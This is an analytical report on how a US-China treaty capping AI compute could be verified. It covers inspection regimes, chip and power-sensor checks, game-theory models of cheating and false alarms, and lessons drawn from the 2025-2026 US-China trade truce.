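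Article X forbids the parties to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means, and requires them to offer asylum to whistleblowers. A state must allow a challenge inspection within 24 hours and accept up to 20 a year. While the inspectors wait, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it.

However, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council's members vote to stop it. A two-member council cannot use that rule, so the United States and China would have to give each other a right to inspect or let someone else decide.

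The limit of 16 chips would also be very hard to police. The drafters expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. They acknowledge that neither government currently has the political will for the treaty, and they propose to build up to it in stages.

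### How long the preparations would take

The main studies agree that inspectors and informants could start soon but that the technical checks need years of work. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle detect cheating largely on its own, so a state would not have to rely on any one of them.

| Layer | Main strength | Main difficulty |
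|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Show most about what the chips do | Parties may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Can work with existing chips | Analysis is unfinished and needs trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use | Depend on the loyalty of those involved |
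| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | One state may be able to act alone | Hard for others to check |

They expect the three technical layers to remain open to evasion until research progresses substantially. The 2026 experiments with power sensors begin to address one of the problems they listed, but the measurements so far come from single chips.

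Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might build and install devices outside the chips within several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. But the system also needs the neutral data centre and a way to make sure that nobody has tampered with the rest of the equipment. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early start because they think generous physical access can often replace missing technology. An early start would therefore depend on access that governments have so far been reluctant to give.

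These studies are less independent than they seem, because several researchers worked on more than one of them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is therefore useful for including Chinese as well as American and European authors. The paper, published on 24 November, distinguishes three kinds of verification, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It finds that the methods vary in maturity and calls for research on mechanisms that both the US and China can trust. Its authors do not speak for their governments, but the paper shows that Chinese and Western researchers can discuss these checks in some detail.

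*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes from the Cold War that states should develop secure ways to inspect hardware and set up a verification system early, even if it is incomplete, with the legal authority to close its gaps when there is the political will. The US government faces some pressure to begin. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked it to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, and IFP recommends that it use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

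### Why proof of compliance can expose secrets

Technical readiness would not guarantee that either government let the inspectors in. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access that proves compliance also exposes military secrets. As Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, summarises their argument, a state wants to see enough of its rival's forces to know that the rival is complying. What it sees may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war, so the rival restricts access. An agreement is possible only if

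access needed for confidence ≤ access the inspected state can safely allow.

For many weapons, no amount of access lets inspectors verify compliance without exposing secrets. The conflict is worst when satellites are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

Early in 1963, for example, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and an inspector who came to check might also spy. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

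Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two properties of a technology that affect this conflict. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian industry and other military work. Daley applies the two variables to computing clusters and finds that they fall between missile silos and biotechnology. Their position depends on what a treaty would limit:

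| What the treaty limits | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | High: satellites can see the silos | Low: silos have no civilian use |
| Biological weapons | Low: a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons | High: industry uses the same equipment |
| Chips in large clusters | Fairly high: the buildings are conspicuous and inspectors can count chips | High: companies and armed forces use the same chips |
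| Size of training runs | Low from outside: the same building can hold legal and illegal work | High, for the same reason |

When banned uses of a technology are easy to tell apart from permitted ones, verifiers do not have to look closely, so it matters less that the technology is widely used for other purposes. A cap on the number of chips in large clusters might therefore be acceptable even though the chips have many other uses. A cap on training runs is more like the ban on biological weapons, which still has no standing inspection system, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets. To judge the size of a run, an inspector might ask about network traffic, how the chips connect and how busy they are. The answers could also show how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for its armed forces.

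### Whether better monitoring makes agreement easier

Daley argues that new sensors can make agreement harder, even though they could provide more evidence with less intrusion. An analyst could combine even a monthly total of chip-hours with satellite images, job advertisements and power data to work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. AI makes such analysis easier, and a rival can store today's data until it has better tools. The inspected state therefore has to assume the worst and provides less data. The other side is then less certain of compliance and asks for more, while domestic opponents of the agreement cite the uncertainty as proof that verification has failed.

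Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals like those measured by power probes to recover the structure and weights of AI models. A probe installed to prove that a chip is not training might therefore help a rival steal the model the chip is running.

One way to protect a data centre's secrets during an inspection is managed access, in which the site controls what inspectors see but still lets them check what they came to check. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site may cover equipment and switch off computers before inspectors enter a room, and the inspectors may choose rooms at random. Similarly, inspectors in a data centre could count chips without connecting anything to them.

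Another approach is to build instruments that disclose as little as possible. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) goes further with a design that records only a few neutron counts instead of a full spectrum, so the inspector learns little more than whether to accept the warhead as genuine.

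The hashes and the neutral data centre apply the same idea to computing. As Lawfare explains, one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can trust the result without seeing the data. The power probes would probably also reveal less to a spy if they took measurements less often. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with only one in every 256 measurements, although they did not test how much a slower sensor would still leak.

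These methods answer Daley's objection best when the verifier receives only a yes or no, and less well when it receives a continuous stream of data. They cannot control what a rival infers from its own satellites and spies. Daley recommends that the inspected state be able to check what each instrument collects, keeps and passes on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but notes that nobody has shown that such protection holds across a whole system against a hostile state. He wants both sides to test what the instruments detect and what they leak before negotiating. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear test monitoring.

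Military data centres would be the hardest to open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues would use more automated checks and allow less physical access there, though they admit that different rules for different sites may look unfair. Exempting these sites completely would be worse, because they would then be the obvious place for a forbidden run. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, which each could do now without any agreement. Foreign inspectors could then later count the chips without seeing anything else the host wanted to hide.

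## When reciprocal restrictions last despite doubt

Even with inspectors, sensors and satellites, two rival states that limited their compute would each have some doubt about whether the other was complying. Monitoring might miss a violation, or report one when nobody had cheated. No court could enforce the deal, so it would last only if each government expected to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theory can show how good the evidence has to be for both governments to expect this.

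### The temptation to cheat

Suppose that in each period between checks, perhaps a year, the United States and China each decide whether to keep to a compute limit or secretly exceed it. If both keep to it, each gets a payoff of R for that period. If both exceed it, each gets P, which is lower because racing is expensive and dangerous. If only one exceeds it, that state gets T, the highest payoff, and the other gets the lowest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because whatever the other does, each state does better by cheating, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

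*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race this way, measuring a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone to make its AI safer therefore loses security immediately. The formula also shows how a deal could fail before verification became an issue. If two equally capable states cared only about the gap between them, they would gain nothing from restraint, because the gap is zero whether both race or both hold back. R is higher than P only if the governments also value something else, such as saving money or avoiding a catastrophe.

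In a single round, both states would cheat. If the game continues, a state that cheats now may lose the benefits of restraint later. That loss matters more to a government with a higher δ (delta), the weight it puts on the next period compared with the present one. With δ = 0.8, a payoff next year counts for 80 per cent of the same payoff this year.

### How good the evidence has to be

Suppose any alarm ends the deal for good, and both states race from then on. In each period, a false alarm sounds with probability *a* if both comply, and a real one sounds with probability *b* if one of them cheats.

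Let W be the value of having the deal, compared with racing for ever. In the current period the deal is worth R − P. If no alarm sounds, which has a probability of 1 − a, the states still have the deal in the next period, when it is again worth W:

W = (R − P) + δ(1 − a)W

Solving for W gives

W = (R − P) ÷ (1 − δ + δa)

A state that cheats for one period gains T − R at once. It also raises the probability of an alarm from *a* to *b*, and an alarm costs it W from the next period on. Compliance therefore pays when

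δ(b − a)W ≥ T − R

or, after substituting for W,

δ(b − a)(R − P) ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ + δa)

As an illustration, take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.8. T − R and R − P are then both 2, so they cancel out and leave

b ≥ 0.25 + 2a

Without false alarms, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because a state that cheats gains for one year but risks losing many years of the other side's restraint. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause in AI development, Gan (2026) uses different payoffs and gets a similar result, with a threshold of about 32 per cent. Both sets of payoffs are invented, so neither figure is an estimate for a real treaty.

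Each percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by two points. If false alarms occur in 10 per cent of compliant periods, the checks must catch 45 per cent of violations for the deal to hold. If they occur in 20 per cent, the checks must catch 65 per cent. Checks that catch 50 per cent are therefore enough in the first case but not in the second. False alarms raise the requirement because a state that may lose the deal even if it complies has less to fear from cheating, and because a deal that will probably end soon is worth less to protect.

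A deal may not last long even if both states keep it. If a false alarm ends the deal, and each period has a 10 per cent chance of one, the deal lasts only ten periods on average.

The false-alarm rate also has to cover both countries. If each runs its own detector, with 50 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms, at least one will raise a false alarm in 19 per cent of the periods when both comply. When one state cheats, the chance of at least one alarm is 55 per cent, but the formula now requires 63 per cent.

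The states would not know each other's payoffs either. With 50 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms, the deal would fail if T were 5.3 instead of 5. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) considers this kind of uncertainty and mentions an earlier approach that maximised "excess deterrence", which in the example would mean aiming for a detection rate well above 45 per cent.

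### Responses short of ending the deal

Ending a deal for good is a drastic response to evidence that may be wrong. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a similar problem in cartels, groups of companies that agree to keep prices high. A member sees the market price but not how much its partners sell. A low price may mean a partner has cheated, or only that demand is weak. The companies can deter cheating by responding to a low price with a price war of fixed length and then returning to the agreement.

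States could likewise race for a fixed time after an alarm. With 50 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms, they would have to race for nine periods to deter cheating, and would spend about half of their time racing. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent would shorten the punishment to five periods, and they would race about 20 per cent of the time.

If the threat of punishment deters all cheating, every alarm is false. The states still have to punish after an alarm, because cheating would become worthwhile if they stopped. A government might find it hard to explain to its public why it was retaliating against a rival that had probably complied.

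Tit for tat, in which each state copies what the other appeared to do in the previous period, is milder, but one error can start a cycle of retaliation. If State A wrongly believes that State B has cheated, it exceeds its own limit. B then retaliates for A's real violation, A retaliates for B's, and they take turns violating the agreement until another error breaks the pattern. Game theorists have proposed that states ignore some apparent violations at random (generous tit for tat) or accept retaliation for their own mistakes without retaliating in turn (contrite tit for tat).

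Ignoring some alarms at random helps only a little in the example, because a state can ignore at most one in six before cheating becomes worthwhile for the other. Follow-up inspections help much more. If inspectors confirm 80 per cent of the real violations that set off an alarm and wrongly confirm 10 per cent of the false alarms, the overall chance of detection falls from 50 to 40 per cent, but the rate of confirmed false alarms falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The deal now requires only a 27 per cent chance of detection, and if both states keep it, it lasts 100 periods on average.

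| Response to an alarm | What happens if both states comply | Value of the deal to each state |
|---|---|---|
| End the deal | It lasts 10 periods on average | 12.1 |
| Race for nine periods, then resume | They keep the limit about half of the time | 12.4 |
| Ignore one alarm in six, otherwise end the deal | It lasts 12 periods on average | 12.5 |
| Inspect, and end the deal only if inspectors confirm a violation | It lasts 100 periods on average | 14.6 |

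The values are totals over all future periods. For comparison, permanent racing is worth 5 and a deal without false alarms is worth 15. The last row leaves out the cost of inspections and assumes that inspectors get in promptly and do not repeat the sensor's mistake. If a software update made permitted work look like training, a second sensor of the same type would probably confirm the false alarm.

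Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. But a penalty equal to the gain from cheating, which is 2 in the example, would be too small, because it would follow only half of the violations and would sometimes hit an innocent state. If the penalty costs D and the deal otherwise continues, compliance pays when δ(b − a)D ≥ T − R, so D must be at least

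2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.4) = 6.25

This is about three times the gain. The suspected state could transfer part of its compute allowance to the other state, so that a false alarm would shift compute between them instead of starting a race. However, the accuser would then benefit from every alarm, so an independent body would have to judge the evidence.

### Inspectors with a limited number of visits

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed detection rate, but inspectors can influence it by choosing when to visit. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector and a party that may want to break a rule. Ideally, the inspector finds a schedule that makes the other side comply.

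*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a game by Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to inspect, and the inspected party knows how many visits are left. Suppose an inspector can visit a state once in two years, and a visit always exposes a violation in progress. If the inspector always goes in the first year, the state will cheat in the second. If the inspector gains as much by catching a violation as it loses by missing one, its best plan is to visit in the first year with a probability of one third. A higher probability would encourage the state to wait for the second year, and a lower one would encourage it to cheat in the first.

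The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has this problem, because it allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year. Once a state has received the twentieth, it knows no more will come until the next year. The two sides could keep some randomly timed inspections outside the limit.

An inspector does better by committing to a random inspection plan. *Recursive Inspection Games* shows that the inspected party then complies as long as inspections remain. Without a commitment, an inspector who expects compliance may skip a visit, which gives the inspected party a reason to cheat. A treaty could provide the commitment by fixing the number of random visits and forbidding either government to waive them.

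Real inspections are also sometimes wrong. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that inspection games can include the probability of a false alarm (*a* in the formula above) and the probability of a missed violation (1 − *b*).

### How distrust colours the evidence

Two officials can see the same alarm, reason correctly and disagree about what it means. Suppose an alarm sounds for 60 per cent of violations and in 10 per cent of compliant periods. One official initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival is cheating. In 100 such cases, the alarm would sound in 12 of the 20 where the rival is cheating and 8 of the 80 where it is complying. Cheating would account for 12 of the 20 alarms, so after an alarm this official should put the chance of cheating at 60 per cent.

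A second official starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance of cheating. Out of 100 such cases, the alarm would sound in 30 of the 50 with cheating and 5 of the 50 with compliance, so an alarm raises this official's estimate to 86 per cent.

| Suspicion before the check | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 60 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 86 per cent | 31 per cent |

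If their government's threshold for retaliation is 75 per cent, only the second official will recommend retaliating. Even after silence, the second official is more suspicious than the first was at the start.

A good record should eventually bring the officials closer to agreement. If the rival either cheats in every period or never does, and the alarm's errors are independent, three periods without an alarm reduce the estimated probability of cheating from 50 per cent to 8 per cent. But this works only if the officials trust the equipment. An official who thinks a skilled cheat would set off the alarm no more often than a compliant state will learn nothing from the absence of alarms.

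*The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, recounts that during the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, John Kennedy and General Maxwell Taylor took the lack of evidence of large Soviet missile deployments as a sign that such deployments were imminent. Misplaced trust can do as much damage as distrust. Stalin was so sure that Hitler would keep their non-aggression pact that he ignored signs of the coming invasion.

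SIPRI also describes an experiment in which student supervisors could watch one worker closely but not another. Both workers produced the same amount, yet almost all the supervisors placed more trust in the one they had not been watching, apparently because the other might have worked only under observation. Similarly, years of clean inspections might persuade a government that the inspections work without making it trust its rival. Verification may therefore fail to build friendship, but a deal that rests on incentives can last without trust.

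Better checks do not always produce clearer evidence. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found several such paradoxes in agreements without an outside enforcer. O'Neill, in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, explains that an alarm from a reliable system is more credible, but a rival is also less likely to cheat under one. Suppose an improved detector catches 90 per cent of violations, gives false alarms in 5 per cent of compliant periods, and deters the rival so well that the official's initial suspicion of cheating is only 5 per cent. An alarm raises that suspicion to 49 per cent, which leaves the official almost completely unsure. The weaker detector gave the second official a much clearer answer, 86 per cent, mainly because cheating had seemed so likely beforehand.

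### What counts as adequate verification

American governments have accepted arms control treaties without being certain they could detect every violation. Woolf (2011) writes in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, that in the 1970s the government called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration introduced a standard of "effective" verification, which also covered violations that carried no military risk but might need a political response. In practice the two standards were similar. When the negotiator Paul Nitze defended the 1987 missile treaty before the Senate, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of getting some sign of a significant violation.

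These standards leave open how high the chance of detection should be. SIPRI contrasts a state's wish to be 90 per cent sure of detecting a secret nuclear test with the view that a 30 per cent chance would deter one. In the example without false alarms, a 30 per cent chance is enough to deter cheating, but it gives much less protection against a government that cheats anyway, because seven in ten violations would go undetected.

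Larger diversions are easier to detect. If the chip accounts discussed earlier raised false alarms in 5 per cent of years without a violation, they would detect a diversion of 12,000 chips 26 per cent of the time. With the example payoffs, the deal needs a 35 per cent chance of detection, which the accounts would reach only when a diversion slightly exceeded 15,000 chips. A smaller diversion may also bring a smaller gain and so need less deterrence. Governments would have to decide how many hidden chips they could tolerate.

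They would also have to defend that decision in public. SIPRI discusses a proposal to end production of nuclear explosive material that would treat verification as adequate if it could detect secret production of more than 10 per cent of the US stockpile over ten years. That averages 1 per cent a year, which SIPRI calculated was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, a former US defence secretary, warned that a president who accepted such a standard would face a political problem.

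Opponents can exploit the remaining uncertainty. Daley cites nuclear tests in large underground cavities, which muffle the seismic signal. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Critics of a test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult cheating this way would be. A dispute about hidden training runs could follow the same pattern, and disclosing more data to settle it might expose military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests.

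The historical record is more encouraging than these disputes. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans, and found no known major failures. Some weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. But all three types of system monitored nuclear weapons or material, which are easier to distinguish from ordinary commercial activity than AI training is.

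SIPRI called game theory "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems because of the assumptions needed to solve the games. This is fair criticism of any attempt to derive a treaty standard from invented payoffs. The models are still useful for identifying changes that make a deal harder to keep, and several features of AI make it harder.

### When cheating could decide the race

The example assumes that a state can always respond after an alarm. In AI, a short period of cheating might give one side a lead so large that the other could no longer respond. Suppose one period of cheating has this effect with probability *w*, and the winner then gets T in every later period, which is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 25. Even if the alarm caught all cheating and gave no false alarms, the deal would fail if *w* were above 37.5 per cent. With 50 per cent detection and 10 per cent false alarms, it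 would fail if *w* were above 2.2 per cent.

A government can therefore be tempted without thinking a decisive lead is likely. Daley points out that a leading state that expects such a lead also has little reason to join a monitoring agreement, since early warning would mainly help its rival. If the leader does not join, the rival may consider attacking before the lead becomes decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that tries to prevent such an attack by signalling that it would not use a decisive advantage against its rival's sovereignty, but an ambitious state would want to send the same signal.

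Faster detection makes defection less dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the most stable agreement is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning. If verification is nearly immediate, a defector may have only hours to make a decisive move. Re-running samples of past work would be too slow to provide such quick verification.

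Slow detection can fail to deter cheating even when cheating would not bring a decisive lead. In the example, if detection were certain but delayed, a state would still comply if it could cheat for three periods before the other side responded, but not if it could cheat for four. More frequent checks shorten the delay, but each adds a chance of a false alarm. If quarterly checks each had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, a deal that both states kept would last only two and a half years on average before a false alarm ended it.

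### Why the time to respond may shrink

In Gan's model, a deal can weaken while both sides keep it. Two countries pause AI development, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes.

Both countries continue to add compute during the pause, so a secret programme that started later would progress faster. After one year of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months. Detection that takes ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

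The countries can compensate with more intensive monitoring, but it eventually costs more than they gain from the pause. In Gan's main example, the pause reaches this limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and a verified commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to 25.5 months. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the limit falls to 10.9 months. This supports limiting the stock of chips as well as their use, because a cap would slow the growth in compute that makes a late breakout so fast.

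The threat to respond must also be credible. Woolf notes that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought the United States would not respond to Soviet violations even if it detected them. Fear of a race is a strong reason to make a deal, but Gan finds that the threat to end the deal can lose its credibility when a race is too dangerous. In one scenario, racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather remain paused than join the race, even after catching the follower cheating. No amount of monitoring deters cheating in that scenario until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

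Gan's model leaves out false alarms and covers only one round of decisions. False alarms would probably make the pause harder to sustain, while the prospect of renewing it in later rounds could make compliance more attractive.

### A fixed limit on a changing technology

A compute limit restrains AI only indirectly, and less so as training methods improve. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by using more compute when it answers questions, without another training run. A state could obey the limit and still reach the level of capability the agreement was meant to prevent.

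This reduces the value of restraint. Suppose R falls from 3 to 2.5 while T stays at 5 and P at 1. A state then gains 2.5 by cheating instead of 2, and mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing. If there are no false alarms, the required chance of detection rises from 25 to 42 per cent. More efficient training also makes a small hidden site more useful, which could raise T.

Baker suggests updating thresholds as algorithms improve. But two rivals would have to agree on each update, and the one with better algorithms would gain from delay. They could agree in advance on a schedule of reductions, but if progress were faster or slower than expected, the limit would soon be too loose or too strict.

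### Unequal partners

The condition for compliance has to hold for each state separately. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline monitoring cost, the pause could not begin. If the leader expects to win 55 per cent of the control at stake in a race, rather than half, the follower gains less from restraint and has more reason to cheat, so the pause can last at most 10.8 months instead of 18.9.

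The states may also differ in how well they can monitor each other. Suppose false alarms occur in 10 per cent of compliant periods, and that each state therefore has reason to comply only if its violations have at least a 45 per cent chance of being detected. If the United States could detect 60 per cent of Chinese violations but China could detect only 35 per cent of American ones, China would have reason to comply but the United States would have reason to cheat. China would know this and might refuse to sign. To get a deal, the United States would have to make its own violations easier for China to detect.

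## What the United States and China have done when they suspected a breach

Between May 2025 and December 2026, the United States and China repeatedly accused each other of breaking their trade agreements. They had no court to decide who was right and no inspectors to establish the facts. Both retaliated at times, but they kept returning to talks, and the truce they reached in October 2025 is still in force. The truce does not limit anyone's compute, but it shows how the two governments behave when each suspects the other of cheating.

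### The Geneva truce and the first charges

In April 2025, as the two countries raised tariffs on each other above 100 per cent, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. On 12 May, after talks in Geneva, they suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) that China would reduce its tariffs and "eliminate retaliation". In the vaguer joint statement, China promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April, but the text did not mention rare earths.

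Importers could confirm the tariff cuts from their next customs bill. The licences caused trouble because China kept the licensing system and American manufacturers complained that approvals were too slow. On 30 May Trump accused China of totally violating the agreement. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, replied on 2 June that the United States had broken the agreement. It cited an American warning, issued the day after the Geneva deal, that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. It also cited an American halt to sales of chip-design software and an American plan to cancel Chinese students' visas.

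Slow licensing was ambiguous evidence of a breach, because Chinese officials may have been holding back magnets to gain leverage, or a small office may have been struggling with a flood of new applications. The American measures were public, but the Geneva text did not clearly forbid them. The two governments never settled who had broken the deal. In London in June, they instead agreed that China would approve licences faster and the United States would lift the software restrictions, which it did in early July. In August they extended the tariff truce to 10 November.

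### The autumn escalation and the Busan truce

At the end of September 2025, BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Until then, a subsidiary could buy American goods unless BIS had listed it by name. On 9 October, China added five more rare earths to its controls and announced that foreign producers using Chinese materials would have to follow its rules, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff.

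China's commerce ministry complained that Washington had kept adding restrictions after trade talks in Madrid in September. But the Geneva statement dealt with measures already in force, and neither side had clearly promised not to introduce new ones. Both could therefore escalate while saying they had kept the agreement.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce, which their governments described differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and to end its retaliation against American chip companies. MOFCOM said only that China would suspend the October controls for a year, while the United States suspended the affiliates rule for the same period,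 as the Greek news site Euro2day reported from the Financial Times.

China's published notices matched MOFCOM's version. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains that one notice, on 7 November, suspended six of the October directives. Two days later, a second notice suspended part of a 2024 ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026. Neither notice suspended the April 2025 licensing rules, so an American official who had read only the White House announcement could have concluded within ten days that China was in breach.

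### New restrictions under the truce

Both governments kept adding restrictions. On 5 November, less than a week after the Busan deal, China told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. In January it told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. In April it issued regulations allowing it to punish foreign companies for discriminating against Chinese supply chains, and foreign states for applying their laws beyond their borders. NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* contrasts this record with the White House's description of the deal. It also notes that the United States opened trade investigations in March into Chinese overcapacity and forced labour. Joe Mazur, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, told NDTV that Beijing wanted a longer truce but was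 preparing in case it did not get one.

Even published rules can confuse outsiders. The Straits Times lists controls on high-end batteries as taking effect on 8 November 2025, whereas Clark Hill says China had suspended controls on battery materials the day before. Anyone can settle that disagreement by looking up the notice.

Rare-earth shipments stayed in dispute. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House said China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, according to Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*. In September the White House was still working with China to return shipments to "appropriate levels", as quoted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Neither government has published a figure for the appropriate level, so outsiders can't tell how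 far short China has fallen.

On 5 August 2026 China retaliated openly. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that MOFCOM barred six American organisations from dealings with China, required case-by-case review of drone exports to the United States and began a security review of imported printers. The ministry blamed the US Federal Communications Commission, which it said had repeatedly restricted Chinese companies since Busan in areas such as drones, routers and testing laboratories. It called its response "overall restrained" and said it wanted to preserve stable trade relations.

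China also suspended follow-up factory inspections that American certification agencies carried out for Chinese certifiers. These were routine product checks, and stopping them was a minor part of the package. But the suspension shows that a government may withdraw inspectors' access over an unrelated dispute, which is a bad sign for plans to station inspectors in data centres.

The August measures did not end the truce. On 23 September, as Xi arrived in Washington, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two countries had extended it from 10 November to 10 January 2027. The United States agreed to the extension even though Bessent said publicly that China, while keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans, was falling short on other farm products (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026)).

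### The chip rule and China's reply

On 16 November 2026, BIS released its rule on compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The next day, MOFCOM said that the American measures "deviate from the important consensus" between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times). The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) takes "consensus" to mean the truce. MOFCOM's charge is hard to assess because published accounts of the Busan meeting include an American promise to suspend the affiliates rule but no general promise to stop restricting chips.

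China could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the mineral ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, a day after BIS put a subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List, MOFCOM extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The suspension covers the ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and stricter reviews of graphite exports, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China has never suspended its ban on exports to American military users.

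Zhou Mi, a researcher at a MOFCOM institute, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China's response would depend on how much the American measures hurt Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch". The extra damage from the rule will depend on how strictly BIS enforces it, and China will need several months to find that out.

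The next dispute began almost immediately, on 25 November, when the United States announced plans for new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, including 20 per cent on Chinese goods. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that MOFCOM called for talks and reserved the right to respond. People familiar with the plans told The Straits Times that the new tariffs would not take the total rate above the level the two sides had agreed. China can check this by adding up the published rates. As of 5 December, China does not appear to have retaliated against the chip rule or the tariff plan.

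### Why the truce has survived

Most of the truce's terms are public acts, so the two governments have argued mainly about what they promised and seldom about what happened.

| Term | How the other side can check it | Dispute so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff rates | Published schedules and importers' bills | Whether new tariffs are consistent with the deal |
| Suspension of export bans and the affiliates rule | Official notices | Whether China promised to suspend its controls or eliminate them |
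| Purchases of soybeans and aircraft | Trade statistics and company announcements | China is behind on some farm products, according to Bessent |
| Rare-earth shipments | Trade statistics and complaints from manufacturers | Whether China is approving enough licences, since May 2025 |

The suspensions are also short and easy to renew. A government that doubts the other's good faith risks only a few more months of restraint by renewing, and it can still threaten to reinstate the suspended rule. China's latest extension runs for two months and ends 17 days after the truce does. If the truce lapses on 10 January, Beijing will have time to see what Washington does before deciding about minerals. Deadlines like these resemble the limited punishments that help players in a repeated game keep cooperating after errors.

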